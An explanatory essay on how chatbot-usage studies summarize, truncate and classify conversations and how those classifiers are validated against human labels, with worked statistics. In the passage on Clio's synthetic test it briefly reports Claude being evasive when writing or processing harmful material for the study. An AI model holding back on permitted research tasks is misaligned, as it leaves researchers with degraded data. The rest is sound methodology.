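### How often summaries leave things out

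*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries leave out of conversations between people and an AI assistant. The model Llama 3.3 70B summarized 192 conversations, each with 4 to 20 turns, with instructions to be concise but include all necessary details. Two trained annotators then checked each summary for ten types of error.

Ramnath and colleagues found that 29.7% of the summaries failed to mention at least one turn, not counting turns that were only greetings. A mention counted even if it left out the details. The missing turns were mostly in the middle of the conversation. On a much stricter test, 73.4% of the summaries left out at least one detail. The researchers call that standard unrealistic, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

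A missing turn could be an assistant reply or a follow-up on the same topic, so the 29.7% isn't the rate at which summaries lose a user's request. But these summaries had two to nine sentences, while Clio's have at most two, so a Clio summary of the same conversation would have less room for a second or third request. The gap between 29.7% here and 7% in Anthropic's review could therefore come largely from the different questions the annotators answered.

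Summaries can also add information that wasn't in the conversation. Ramnath and colleagues found at least one hallucination error in 70.3% of the summaries they examined. Their category is broad and includes swapped turns and changed meanings as well as invented content. One type of error is giving a reason that nobody stated, such as saying that a user wanted a steak recipe because they were hungry. That wouldn't change a topic label, but if a summarizer added that a question was "for a school project", it could create a false positive for coursework.

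Summaries written by people also leave out a lot. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) gave them 38.7 out of 100 for completeness on everyday conversations and 15.1 on meetings. The best language models scored substantially higher. Much of the loss therefore comes from shortening the text, and a better summarizer can remove only some of it.

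Any count of omissions also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches model-written hospital summaries for missing facts. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from those the tool found, but only 3.3 from those found by a pipeline built entirely on language models. These numbers don't carry over to chatbot conversations, because patient records are longer and denser than most chats, but a low count of omissions in an audit may still be the result of a poor search.

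A model can be the auditor, but its accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to detect missed turns and measured their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on summaries with the error and on those without it. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 83%, Llama 3.1 70B 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60% and Qwen2.5 32B 55%.

### Labels from transcripts and labels from summaries

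The most direct test is to label the same conversations twice, once from the transcript and once from the summary. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 Microsoft Copilot sessions in which users had uploaded images. For each session, a model wrote two summaries of at most 50 words each, one of the user's task and one of the image and what the user wanted done with it. Two people and GPT-4o mini then gave each session up to two labels from a list of ten capabilities, such as recognizing objects or extracting text.

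They measured agreement with *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and with the *hit rate*, the share of sessions where two sets of labels have at least one label in common:

| Comparison | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model and people, from transcripts | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Model and people, from summaries | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| People's labels from transcripts and from summaries | 0.73 | 0.91 |

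Ye and colleagues conclude that the summaries preserve the information needed for labeling. The first two rows seem to support this, since the model did almost as well with summaries as without them. But Ye and colleagues describe the model's scores as comparisons with human labels "under each condition", which suggests that the people in the second row had also read only the summaries. If so, when a summary left out a request, the model and the people would both miss it and still agree.

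The third row is more informative because the people saw different text. Their agreement was 0.73, a little lower than the 0.78 that two people reached in a separate test when both labeled from summaries. So switching from transcripts to summaries changed the labels slightly more than switching from one person to another. That is a modest loss for broad categories. The hit rate misses part of this loss because a session still counts as a hit when the main label is kept and the second is lost. The transcripts were also incomplete because nobody could see the images.

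A study of Japanese medical videos found a much larger effect. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, took 74 long YouTube videos, of which one researcher had labeled 64 as fake and 10 as real. A classifier with a fixed prompt labeled each video from the full transcript and from three shorter versions of it:

| Version of the transcript | Fake videos missed (of 64) | Real videos labeled fake (of 10) | Share labeled fake |
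|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 6 | 93% |
| Health-related sentences, in the original words | 9 | 4 | 80% |
| Passages retrieved by a search system | 14 | 3 | 72% |
| Summary | 32 | 2 | 46% |

The true share of fake videos was 86%. Replacing full transcripts with summaries cut sensitivity from 98% to 50% and roughly halved the measured share. The false-positive rate improved from 60% to 20%, but this figure is very uncertain because there were only ten real videos. The summaries came from a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have kept more information.

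Wake and colleagues found that emotional, social and conversational language became less common in the summaries, while institutional and technical terms stood out more. They suggest that this made dubious videos read as more coherent and authoritative. Something similar could happen with chatbot conversations when a label depends on how people express themselves. A summary will usually still show that someone asked about sleeping pills, but it may lose the tone that made the question alarming. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio's summaries can miss sarcasm and misread slang.

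Summaries can also improve labels if they don't replace the conversation. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a large increase in accuracy when a model first summarized all the conversations, then labeled them with that summary as context. The human raters had also found that reading several conversations often made it clear how to label one of them. A request for quiz questions is easier to label as work if other conversations show that the user is a teacher.

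### Cutting conversations short

Unlike summarization, truncation leaves the remaining text unchanged, preserving its tone and wording, but it removes everything beyond the cutoff.

OpenAI's classifier sees only the ten messages before the one it labels, so it can miss earlier context. If a teacher mentions her job in her first message and writes "give me five more questions" thirty messages later, the classifier may have no sign that this is work. The window doesn't favor topics at the start or end of a conversation, because the researchers drew messages at random. The limit of 5,000 characters per message, or about 800 words of English, causes trouble when people paste in long documents. If the pipeline keeps the beginning of each message, it could cut off a question that a user typed after pasting a contract.

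*Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarizing dialogue as it arrives, distinguishes three things that a message may lack when the classifier or summarizer isn't given the earlier messages. One is a *referent*, as in "make it shorter", where "it" could be a wedding speech or a sales report. Another is an *attribute*, such as the age of the child whose fever the user described earlier. The third is a *relation* to the earlier conversation, such as the reason for a request or a condition attached to it. A missing referent would mostly affect topic labels, while a missing relation would matter more for labels about work or intent.

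In their four-country study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead based topic labels on the first five exchanges of each conversation. This works well if people stay on one topic. If they tend to start with a task and then move on to personal matters, the labels will overstate tasks and understate personal matters in every country, and the error will be larger where conversations are longer.

### Long agent sessions

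Both kinds of loss get worse when the chatbot works as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps by running code, searching files or using other software. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of steps. If a pipeline counts each step as a message, the ten messages before the last one may contain only program output, without the user's instruction. If the pipeline keeps the first five exchanges instead, researchers can still measure what people ask for, but not how the AI behaved, because a mistake such as deleting the wrong files may come hours later.

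Summaries have to compress long agent sessions much more than short chats. Clio's cost estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and a summary of 100, which is ten-to-one compression. A 100-token summary of a 200,000-token agent session would compress it 2,000 to one. Two sentences can still state the overall goal, but side requests and changes of plan would rarely fit. If people move from short chats to long sessions, summaries will probably omit more each year even if nobody changes the prompt.

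One alternative is to label a long conversation in pieces. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a method that splits each conversation into chunks of, for example, 10 or 20 turns, labels the chunks that have one coherent topic, and takes a majority vote. The classifier reads the whole conversation, but the vote still discards minority topics. A conversation with four chunks about code and one about back pain would be labeled as code.

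Researchers could instead count a conversation as health-related if any chunk is. That would capture the back pain, but false positives would add up. If the classifier wrongly labels 2% of chunks as health and its mistakes are independent, a ten-chunk session with no health content has an 18% chance of counting as health-related (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Long sessions would then seem to involve health more often just because they are long. Reporting the share of chunks avoids this problem, but the result is not comparable with a share of conversations.

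## Checking a classifier against human labels

Researchers estimate how often a classifier is wrong by having people label some of the same messages and comparing the two sets of labels. This comparison, called *validation*, works only if the human labels are more accurate than the classifier's, and people often disagree about what a message is for.

### How a validation works

Researchers first choose which items to label. A random sample gives agreement figures that apply to the conversations it was drawn from, but it may include very few examples of a rare category. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) therefore recommends balancing the items across categories. Precision and kappa change with how common a category is, so values measured on a balanced set apply only to that set.

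Several people then label every item *blind*, without seeing the classifier's answer or one another's. They need the same text and instructions as the classifier, because otherwise a disagreement may only mean that they read different things. The researchers combine the human labels for each item into a reference label, usually the most common one (the *plurality*), and compare the classifier's label with it.

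Researchers can't test a prompt on the same items they used to improve it. Suppose ten prompts each give the right label 80% of the time, and a researcher tries them all on 46 messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will on average look about 89% accurate by luck. Researchers therefore choose the prompt on *development items* and measure its accuracy on separate *test items*. Fang and colleagues also advise deciding in advance how much agreement the study needs. A classifier accurate enough to show that cooking is a minor topic may still be too inaccurate to rank two topics five percentage points apart.

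### OpenAI's results

Chatterji and colleagues validated the classifiers behind *How People Use ChatGPT* on messages from WildChat, which may not resemble ChatGPT's private logs. Three in-house annotators labeled 149 messages, and a senior annotator broke ties. Two annotators labeled 100 messages for work activities. The researchers used 46 other items to choose prompts and models.

They also tested a classifier for *interaction quality*, which judges from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. The results, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

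| Label | Kappa between two people | Kappa among all the people | Kappa between model and plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related or not | 0.66 | 0.66 [0.54, 0.76] | 0.83 [0.72, 0.92] |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.60 [0.51, 0.68] | 0.74 [0.64, 0.83] |
| Broad topic | 0.47 | 0.46 [0.38, 0.53] | 0.56 [0.46, 0.65] |
| Interaction quality | 0.20 | 0.13 [0.04, 0.22] | 0.14 [0.01, 0.27] |
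| Work activity (332 options) | 0.37 | 0.34 [0.23, 0.45] | – |
| Work activity (41 options) | 0.36 | 0.33 [0.22, 0.44] | – |

The first column averages over pairs of annotators. The second uses *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for any number of annotators. The last two rows have no plurality because they had only two annotators, and neither can outvote the other.

For the 332 work activities, Chatterji and colleagues report agreement between the two human labelers as 0.37 in their table but 0.27 in their text. For the 41 broader activities, agreement with the model counted as a third labeler is 0.47 in the table but 0.40 in the text. Both figures for the two human labelers are low, so the shares of individual work activities are among the least certain numbers in the study.

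The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. For the work labels, the researchers found little bias either way. The intent classifier mostly confused Asking with Doing and chose Doing somewhat more often than people did, so its mistakes probably don't explain why Asking came out as the most common intent.

The topic errors are less reassuring. Compared with people, the classifier chose Practical Guidance too often and Seeking Information too rarely, which would exaggerate how much more common Practical Guidance is. It also chose Technical Help and Self-Expression too rarely. Two of the paper's most quoted findings are that programming and companionship make up only small shares of ChatGPT use, and these errors would make both shares look smaller than they are. The effect might be slight, but 149 messages are too few to tell. If a topic makes up 5% of the test items, the estimate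 for that topic depends on about seven messages. Chatterji and colleagues also publish shares for narrower topics, such as tutoring, but report agreement only for the broad ones.

Interaction quality was barely measurable. Annotators had to judge whether the user was satisfied with the chatbot's reply after seeing only the user's messages. The model chose "bad" slightly less often than people did on the test items, but more often on the development items. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task, and because its labels partly matched users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

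### Why the model seems to beat people

In the first three rows of the table, the model agrees with the plurality more than people agree with each other. A model that is no more accurate than a person, or even slightly less accurate, can produce this pattern.

A model can agree with the plurality label more often than two annotators agree with each other, even if it is less accurate than they are, because voting removes most individual mistakes. Suppose that half of all messages are about work, and that three annotators each label 90% of messages correctly, with unrelated mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. The plurality is right when at least two of the three are right, which happens 97.2% of the time. A model that is also 90% accurate then agrees with the plurality on about 88% of messages,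 for a kappa of 0.76. A model that is only 85% accurate gets 0.66, still above the 0.64 between two annotators.

It is fairer to compare the model with one person at a time. Chatterji and colleagues don't report that figure, but it can be estimated from the Fleiss' kappa they computed with the model as a fourth labeler. For work-related messages, adding the model raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.68. Four labelers form six pairs, and the model belongs to three of them, so its average agreement with one person must have been about 0.70. The same calculation gives roughly 0.66 for Asking, Doing or Expressing, 0.50 for topic and 0.07 for interaction quality. On the first three tasks, then, the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and perhaps slightly better. Most of the apparent gap between 0.83 and 0.66 comes from comparing the model with the plurality label instead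 of with one person.

The classifier can also agree with the plurality of annotators when both are wrong. If a teacher asks for a summary of a chapter, three annotators and the classifier might all assume that the user is a student and label the message as unrelated to work. The validation would count this as a success, and if someone who knew the user gave the correct label, it would count that as a mistake. Adding annotators would reduce careless errors but not errors caused by assumptions that everyone shares.

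### Human disagreement as a limit

Noise in the human labels lowers even a good classifier's score. Fang and colleagues argue that it isn't reasonable to expect near-perfect agreement from a model on a task where people reach only moderate agreement.

The example above shows roughly how much this matters. If the kappa between two people is 0.64, a perfect classifier would get a kappa of 0.94 against the plurality label of three people. If it is 0.20, as for interaction quality, a perfect classifier would get about 0.63. OpenAI's classifier got 0.14, so noise in the human labels alone probably doesn't explain the result. The comparison is rough because it assumes two equally common labels, unrelated mistakes and a right answer for every message. The text may not show whether a user was satisfied, and then even careful labeling couldn't recover it.

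### Equal kappa, opposite bias

Even a high kappa doesn't show whether the measured share is right. Suppose that two classifiers label the same 1,000 messages, of which people labeled 500 as work. Classifier A tends to miss work messages:

| | People: work | People: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A: work | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Classifier A: not work | 100 | 480 | 580 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

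Classifier B tends to see work where there is none:

| | People: work | People: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier B: work | 480 | 100 | 580 |
| Classifier B: not work | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both classifiers match the human labels on 880 messages. Chance agreement is 50% for each, so each has a kappa of (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. But A labels 42% of messages as work, while B labels 58% as work.

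Disagreements in either direction lower kappa, but those in opposite directions cancel out in the percentage of items assigned to a category. A validation should therefore also report the share of items that the classifier and the people each put in that category. A small test set gives only a rough estimate of the difference between the two shares. If about half of OpenAI's 149 test messages concerned work, a kappa of 0.83 would mean that the model disagreed with the plurality of human labelers on about 13 of the 149. Even if those 13 split almost evenly between the two directions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in shares would be nearly 5 percentage points.

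Kappa is less informative when there are more than two categories. Its usual form gives the same weight to confusing two similar topics as to confusing cooking with programming. It also combines all topics into one number, so it doesn't show whether most of the errors are in a single topic.

### When people see a model's reading first

Validation assumes that people label independently of the classifier. In OpenAI's case, the annotators weren't fully independent of language models. The messages before the one to be labeled can be long, so Chatterji and colleagues gave annotators a model-written summary of them, one sentence of at most 25 words. They don't make clear whether annotators saw the summary instead of the earlier messages or in addition to them.

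The précis gave annotators more than background, because its prompt told the model to state what the user wanted in the last message, the one they were labeling. One example in the prompt reads "User is rewriting email to neighbors about plumbing to be more friendly". Anyone who reads that has nearly been told that the topic is Writing, the intent is Doing and the message isn't about work. If the précis was wrong, all three annotators could make the same mistake, and a classifier built on a similar model might make it too. Such shared mistakes would raise agreement among the annotators and between them and the classifier. Chatterji and colleagues report no test with annotators who worked without the précis, so the size of this effect is unknown.

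Showing people a model's actual labels has a large effect, at least on subjective tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labeled 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19, using 20 labels such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to catch the virus. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels and could accept or reject them.

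Without suggestions, a majority of workers independently chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The increase is an example of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. Workers with suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident.

Anchoring can make a validation look much better than it should. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels hadn't changed. Unassisted workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out anchoring, because anchoring can raise agreement too. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in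 advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

Schroeder and colleagues deliberately used an ambiguous task, and they note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. An older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), reached a milder conclusion. Students who labeled tweets with a model's suggestions accepted around 70% of them, and this rate didn't rise as they got used to the model. They also corrected many of its errors. These corrections show that the students were paying attention, but they don't show which labels the students would have chosen without suggestions, and those are the labels needed to validate a classifier.

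Fang and colleagues list several ways to save time, including having a strong model draft the reference labels for people to verify. The New York experiment is a good reason to avoid this for ambiguous categories. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a safer order to label short texts by who could have said them, such as a child or a vegetarian. The annotators made their own judgments first. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of items, plus some where a model's label differed from the annotator's, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

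The random selection is important. If the expert had reviewed only disagreements over yes-or-no labels, every correction would have changed the annotator's label to the model's, and mistakes that the annotator and the model shared would never have been reviewed.

### Can a model replace an annotator?

Kappa has no natural cutoff for deciding whether a classifier is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

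The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the model or the excluded person agrees with more of the remaining annotators, counting a tie in favor of both. This gives the percentage of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the percentage for the reverse. The model "wins" against that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus ε, an allowance for models being cheaper. The researchers suggest an ε of 10 percentage points when the annotators are crowd workers, 15 for trained workers and 20 for experts. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

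This avoids the unfair comparison with a plurality, because the model and the person are compared with the same remaining annotators. But the result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues tested models on ten datasets and found that almost all of them failed when ε was below 5 points and almost all passed when it was above 30. With ε at 20, a model may do noticeably worse than an expert and still count as an acceptable replacement.

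Rare categories cause a more serious problem. Suppose that 2 of 100 messages show signs of acute distress and three annotators label all 100 correctly. A classifier that always answers "no distress" ties with each annotator on 98 messages and loses on 2. It passes because it trails by only 2 points, even though its sensitivity is zero. Calderon and colleagues describe a way to reweight the items when labels are this unbalanced, which anyone testing a classifier for a rare category would need.

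*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that handles this case better. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement among the people. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, that the swap increases disagreement by more than a tenth. Because the test corrects for chance agreement, the classifier that always answers "no distress" would fail. The annotators also don't all have to label the same items.

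Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts on the test items gives a model several chances to pass. Results varied widely by task. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, while none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed with each other almost perfectly. On one set of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

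OpenAI's 149 messages with three annotators would be enough for either test. Based on the estimates above, the work, intent and topic classifiers would have a good chance of passing the newer one. The interaction quality classifier could also pass, even though it hardly agrees with anyone. Replacing one annotator with the model would reduce agreement from 0.13 to about 0.09. This estimated loss of 0.04 is within the allowed loss of almost 0.09, which is a tenth of the human disagreement of 0.87. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model giving random answers can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

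Passing either test means the model could take one annotator's place on a panel. In usage studies, however, the model replaces the entire panel for a million messages. When three annotators are biased in different directions, their biases partly cancel out. A single classifier's bias affects every label, so a model that passes can still measure a share that is off by several percentage points.

### Keeping the disagreement

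The methods so far reduce several human labels to one or look for the signal that people share. This removes mistakes when a message has one right answer, but loses information if the message could reasonably have two.

Using a majority vote can also make the reference share depend on how many annotators the researchers hired, even when the messages are the same. Suppose that 30% of messages are clearly about work, 50% clearly aren't, and 20% are ambiguous, such as a request to make an email more formal with no sign of who sent it. Each annotator has a 40% chance of labeling an ambiguous message "work". With one annotator, the share of work messages is 38% on average. With a majority vote of three it is 37%, with nine it is about 35%, and with a very large number it approaches 30%.

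Researchers could instead keep every vote, so that a message two out of three people labeled as work counts as two-thirds of a work message. The average would then be 38% no matter how many people they hired. They could also report that 30% of messages are clearly work and another 20% could be. That is harder to quote than a single percentage, but it separates uncertainty about the messages from mistakes by the classifier.

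Gao and colleagues took disagreement as a sign that their definitions needed work, so they wrote more detailed rules. This makes more sense when people disagree because the instructions are vague than when they disagree because they have different perspectives. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognizes a message as offensive. Using the most common label would record that message as harmless.

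A model can pass a replacement test without reflecting the views of a minority of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who held different views, and found that a model that always gave the larger group's label usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. For two groups and 149 messages, that is 894 labels instead of 447. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version for when researchers don't know who belongs to which group, in which a model also fails if it makes the panel agree too much.

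## Validating when nobody may read the logs

OpenAI's validation results, such as the kappa of 0.83 for work-related messages, describe the classifier's labels on WildChat. They apply to ChatGPT's own logs only if the classifier does equally well there. Researchers have several substitutes for reading private logs, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Substitute | What it tests | What it assumes |
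|---|---|---|
| Public conversations | Labels on real messages that anyone can read | Private messages in the same category are equally easy to label |
| Synthetic conversations | Whether the pipeline recovers topics chosen in advance | Model-written text resembles what users type |
| Review by authorized staff | Labels on the private logs themselves | A small sample is enough, and outsiders can trust the reviewers |
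| Ratings and other indirect signals | Whether labels vary with something they should vary with | The signal reflects what the label describes |
| Donated conversations | Labels on full histories from the same product | Donors use the chatbot much as other people do |
| Surveys linked to usage | Whether labels fit what people report about themselves | Respondents are typical and describe their use accurately |

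### Public conversations

WildChat contains roughly a million conversations, collected by offering free access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of roughly the same size. Their main advantage is that anyone can repeat a validation done on them. Chatterji and colleagues ran their classifiers on 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results, so a reader who thinks 149 test messages are too few can label more and compare those labels with the classifiers' output.

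These collections overrepresent technical users, though, because the people in them chose a non-standard interface, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that they differed markedly from traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested a model's limits, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". The largest category on Claude.ai was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations.

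Such differences could affect OpenAI's validation. On WildChat, the topic classifier assigned the Multimedia label, which covers requests for images, more often than people did. It may have labeled requests for Midjourney prompts, which are text, as requests for images. If so, much of this error would disappear on ChatGPT, where people can ask for the image directly. Chatterji and colleagues don't break the errors down far enough to check this.

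Public datasets can also become unavailable. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), the creators of ShareGPT, an open dataset of ChatGPT conversations, withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other personal information. In the paper's survey, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. People willing to publish theirs may therefore differ from other users in what they discuss as well as in how technical they are.

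### When error rates carry over

A stand-in corpus can still be useful when its mix of topics differs from that of the private logs. Researchers can measure the error rate within each topic and weight those rates by each topic's share of the private logs. This gives the correct overall error rate if conversations within each topic are equally hard to label in both datasets, but the estimate can be badly wrong if they aren't.

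Suppose that all work messages are about either programming or writing, and that researchers want to know a work classifier's sensitivity:

| | Programming | Writing | All work messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work messages in the stand-in corpus | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of work messages in the private logs | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Sensitivity in the stand-in corpus | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Sensitivity in the private logs, case 1 | 95% | 70% | 77.5% |
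| Sensitivity in the private logs, case 2 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |

The stand-in corpus gives an overall sensitivity of 90%, which is too high in both cases because it contains so much programming. Reweighting by topic gives:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

This is exactly right in case 1 but still 14 points too high in case 2, because the classifier finds only half of the work-related writing requests in the private logs. That could happen if people in the public corpus paste in whole business memos, while people in the private logs type "make this sound nicer" above two lines of text.

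Nobody can tell the two cases apart using only the labels, because they would also need correct labels for some of the private writing requests. Software can compare other features of the two sets, such as message length, language and number of turns, without anyone reading them, and researchers can reweight by those features as well. But two messages of the same length on the same topic can still differ in whether the user mentions a boss.

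The weights are also uncertain, because researchers know only the mix of messages that the classifier labeled as work, not the true mix of work messages in the private logs. In case 1, the classifier misses a larger share of writing messages than of programming messages. If there are no false positives, programming would make up about 37% of the labeled work messages instead of 30%, and using those weights would give a sensitivity of 79%. That error is small compared with the one in case 2.

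### Conversations written by a model

Synthetic conversations don't need human labels, because researchers choose the topic before a model writes the text. Tamkin and colleagues used them to test Clio from start to finish. They listed broad categories, such as financial planning and investment, and a version of Claude trained without the usual refusals proposed narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote opening messages on these topics, randomly varying the length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if answering a real user.

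The generated dataset contained 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories and 19,488 concerning conversations in 18 categories, such as questions about dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the original categories. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones in the right category. Random guessing among 20 categories would be right 5% of the time.

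Tamkin and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Claude can be evasive when processing harmful material. It can also be evasive when writing such material, which lowered the quality of the test conversations. Finally, some concerning categories overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

Under the second explanation, some reference labels could be wrong. If Claude was supposed to write a request for dangerous medical advice but wrote a bland question about first aid, Clio would be marked wrong for describing the conversation correctly. The 84% could therefore understate how well Clio handles the text it received.

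For real conversations, the bigger worry is that both figures are too high. A synthetic conversation starts from a category name, so it usually has one clear topic and states it in typical words. Real users change the subject, paste in half a document, misspell things and refer to something they said last week. Using the same model family for writing and labeling makes this worse. If Claude associates financial planning with retirement accounts and index funds, it will tend to write about those things and easily recognize them when labeling. It would be less likely to write a conversation about whether to lend money to a cousin, which it might also fail to recognize as financial planning.

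The test also gave Clio the correct list of broad categories, so the 94% doesn't measure how well Clio would discover them. When Tamkin and colleagues let Clio build its own top-level categories, the results were mostly sensible, but many questions about geopolitics were placed under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

A close match between the original and reconstructed shares can also come from how the test set is built. If all 20 categories were the same size and the wrong 6% spread evenly among the others, each category would gain exactly as many conversations as it lost. Every measured share would then be a perfect 5%, and this would still be true if half of the labels were wrong. Real topics vary enormously in size. With the same error rates, a topic that makes up 0.5% of traffic would have a measured share of about 0.8%, because it would gain more from the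 larger topics than it lost to them. (The categories in Clio's test weren't exactly equal. Academic cheating had 763 conversations, while the average for the concerning categories was 1,083.)

A harder test would use another company's model to write the conversations and include some with several topics or none that fits the list.

### Review by authorized staff

Anthropic allows a small number of employees to read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy or auditing its safety systems. This access let Tamkin and colleagues compare 200 real conversations with their summaries. The results of such a check don't have to be extrapolated from other data, as long as the reviewers sample from the same traffic that the percentages describe.

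The main weakness of this check is its small sample. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about five on a topic that makes up 5% of traffic. Even if the classifier found all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 48% to 100%. Outsiders also can't repeat the check or see which cases the reviewers disagreed on.

Staff who enforce usage policies mostly see conversations that a classifier has flagged, so they can count false alarms but not the harmful conversations it missed. To look for such misses, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and treated these ratings as correct. They looked for clusters with high ratings that the safety classifiers rarely flagged. In one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations.

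Human reviewers and Claude rated the same 200 conversations and ranked them in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). But half of those conversations came from a set that safety tools had flagged. A high correlation is easier to reach on a sample with many clearly harmless and many clearly harmful conversations than on ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless. The correlation also doesn't show whether Claude and the reviewers use the same threshold for "concerning".

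### Ratings and other indirect signals

Users sometimes provide a reference label themselves. OpenAI's interaction quality classifier barely agreed with human annotators, so Chatterji and colleagues also compared it with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. They sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept the replies that users had rated and then followed with another message for the classifier to judge. This left about 60,000 items. Based on ChatGPT's total traffic over that year, roughly one message in a thousand met both conditions.

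Of all the ratings, 86% were thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to choose "good" as "bad". After a thumbs-down, it chose the two about equally often. Leaving out the messages that the classifier labeled "unknown", and assuming that these were equally common after both ratings, 100 rated replies would look like this:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
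| Classifier: good | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Classifier: bad | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The labels contain some information about satisfaction. Their kappa with the user ratings in this table is about 0.39, well above the 0.14 with human annotators. Yet more than half of the "bad" labels follow a thumbs-up, and a classifier that always answered "good" would match the ratings slightly more often than the labels do (86% against 85%). The real figures for "bad" are probably worse, because the table excludes the "unknown" labels. Chatterji and colleagues found that these were split about evenly between the two ratings, although thumbs-down ratings were much rarer, so excluding them removes a larger share of the thumbs-down ratings.

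This sample can support the claim that replies labeled "good" tend to please users more than replies labeled "bad". It can't show what share of all replies please users, because people who press a button may be happier, angrier or more engaged than people who don't. It also can't give error rates for unrated messages, where satisfaction may be milder and harder to detect. Because the sample includes only replies followed by another message, it excludes anyone who got a useless answer and left. The classifier can't label those conversations in ordinary use either, so its published results have the same gap.

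Timing can provide a rough check on topic labels, which ratings can't check because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a question was about tax or travel. Anthropic found that conversations in tax-related clusters were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. If the tax clusters had shown no peak in April, something would have been wrong with them. But a classifier that missed half of all tax questions year-round would show the same eightfold rise, so this kind of check can't establish that the measured share of tax conversations is right.

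### Donated conversations and linked surveys

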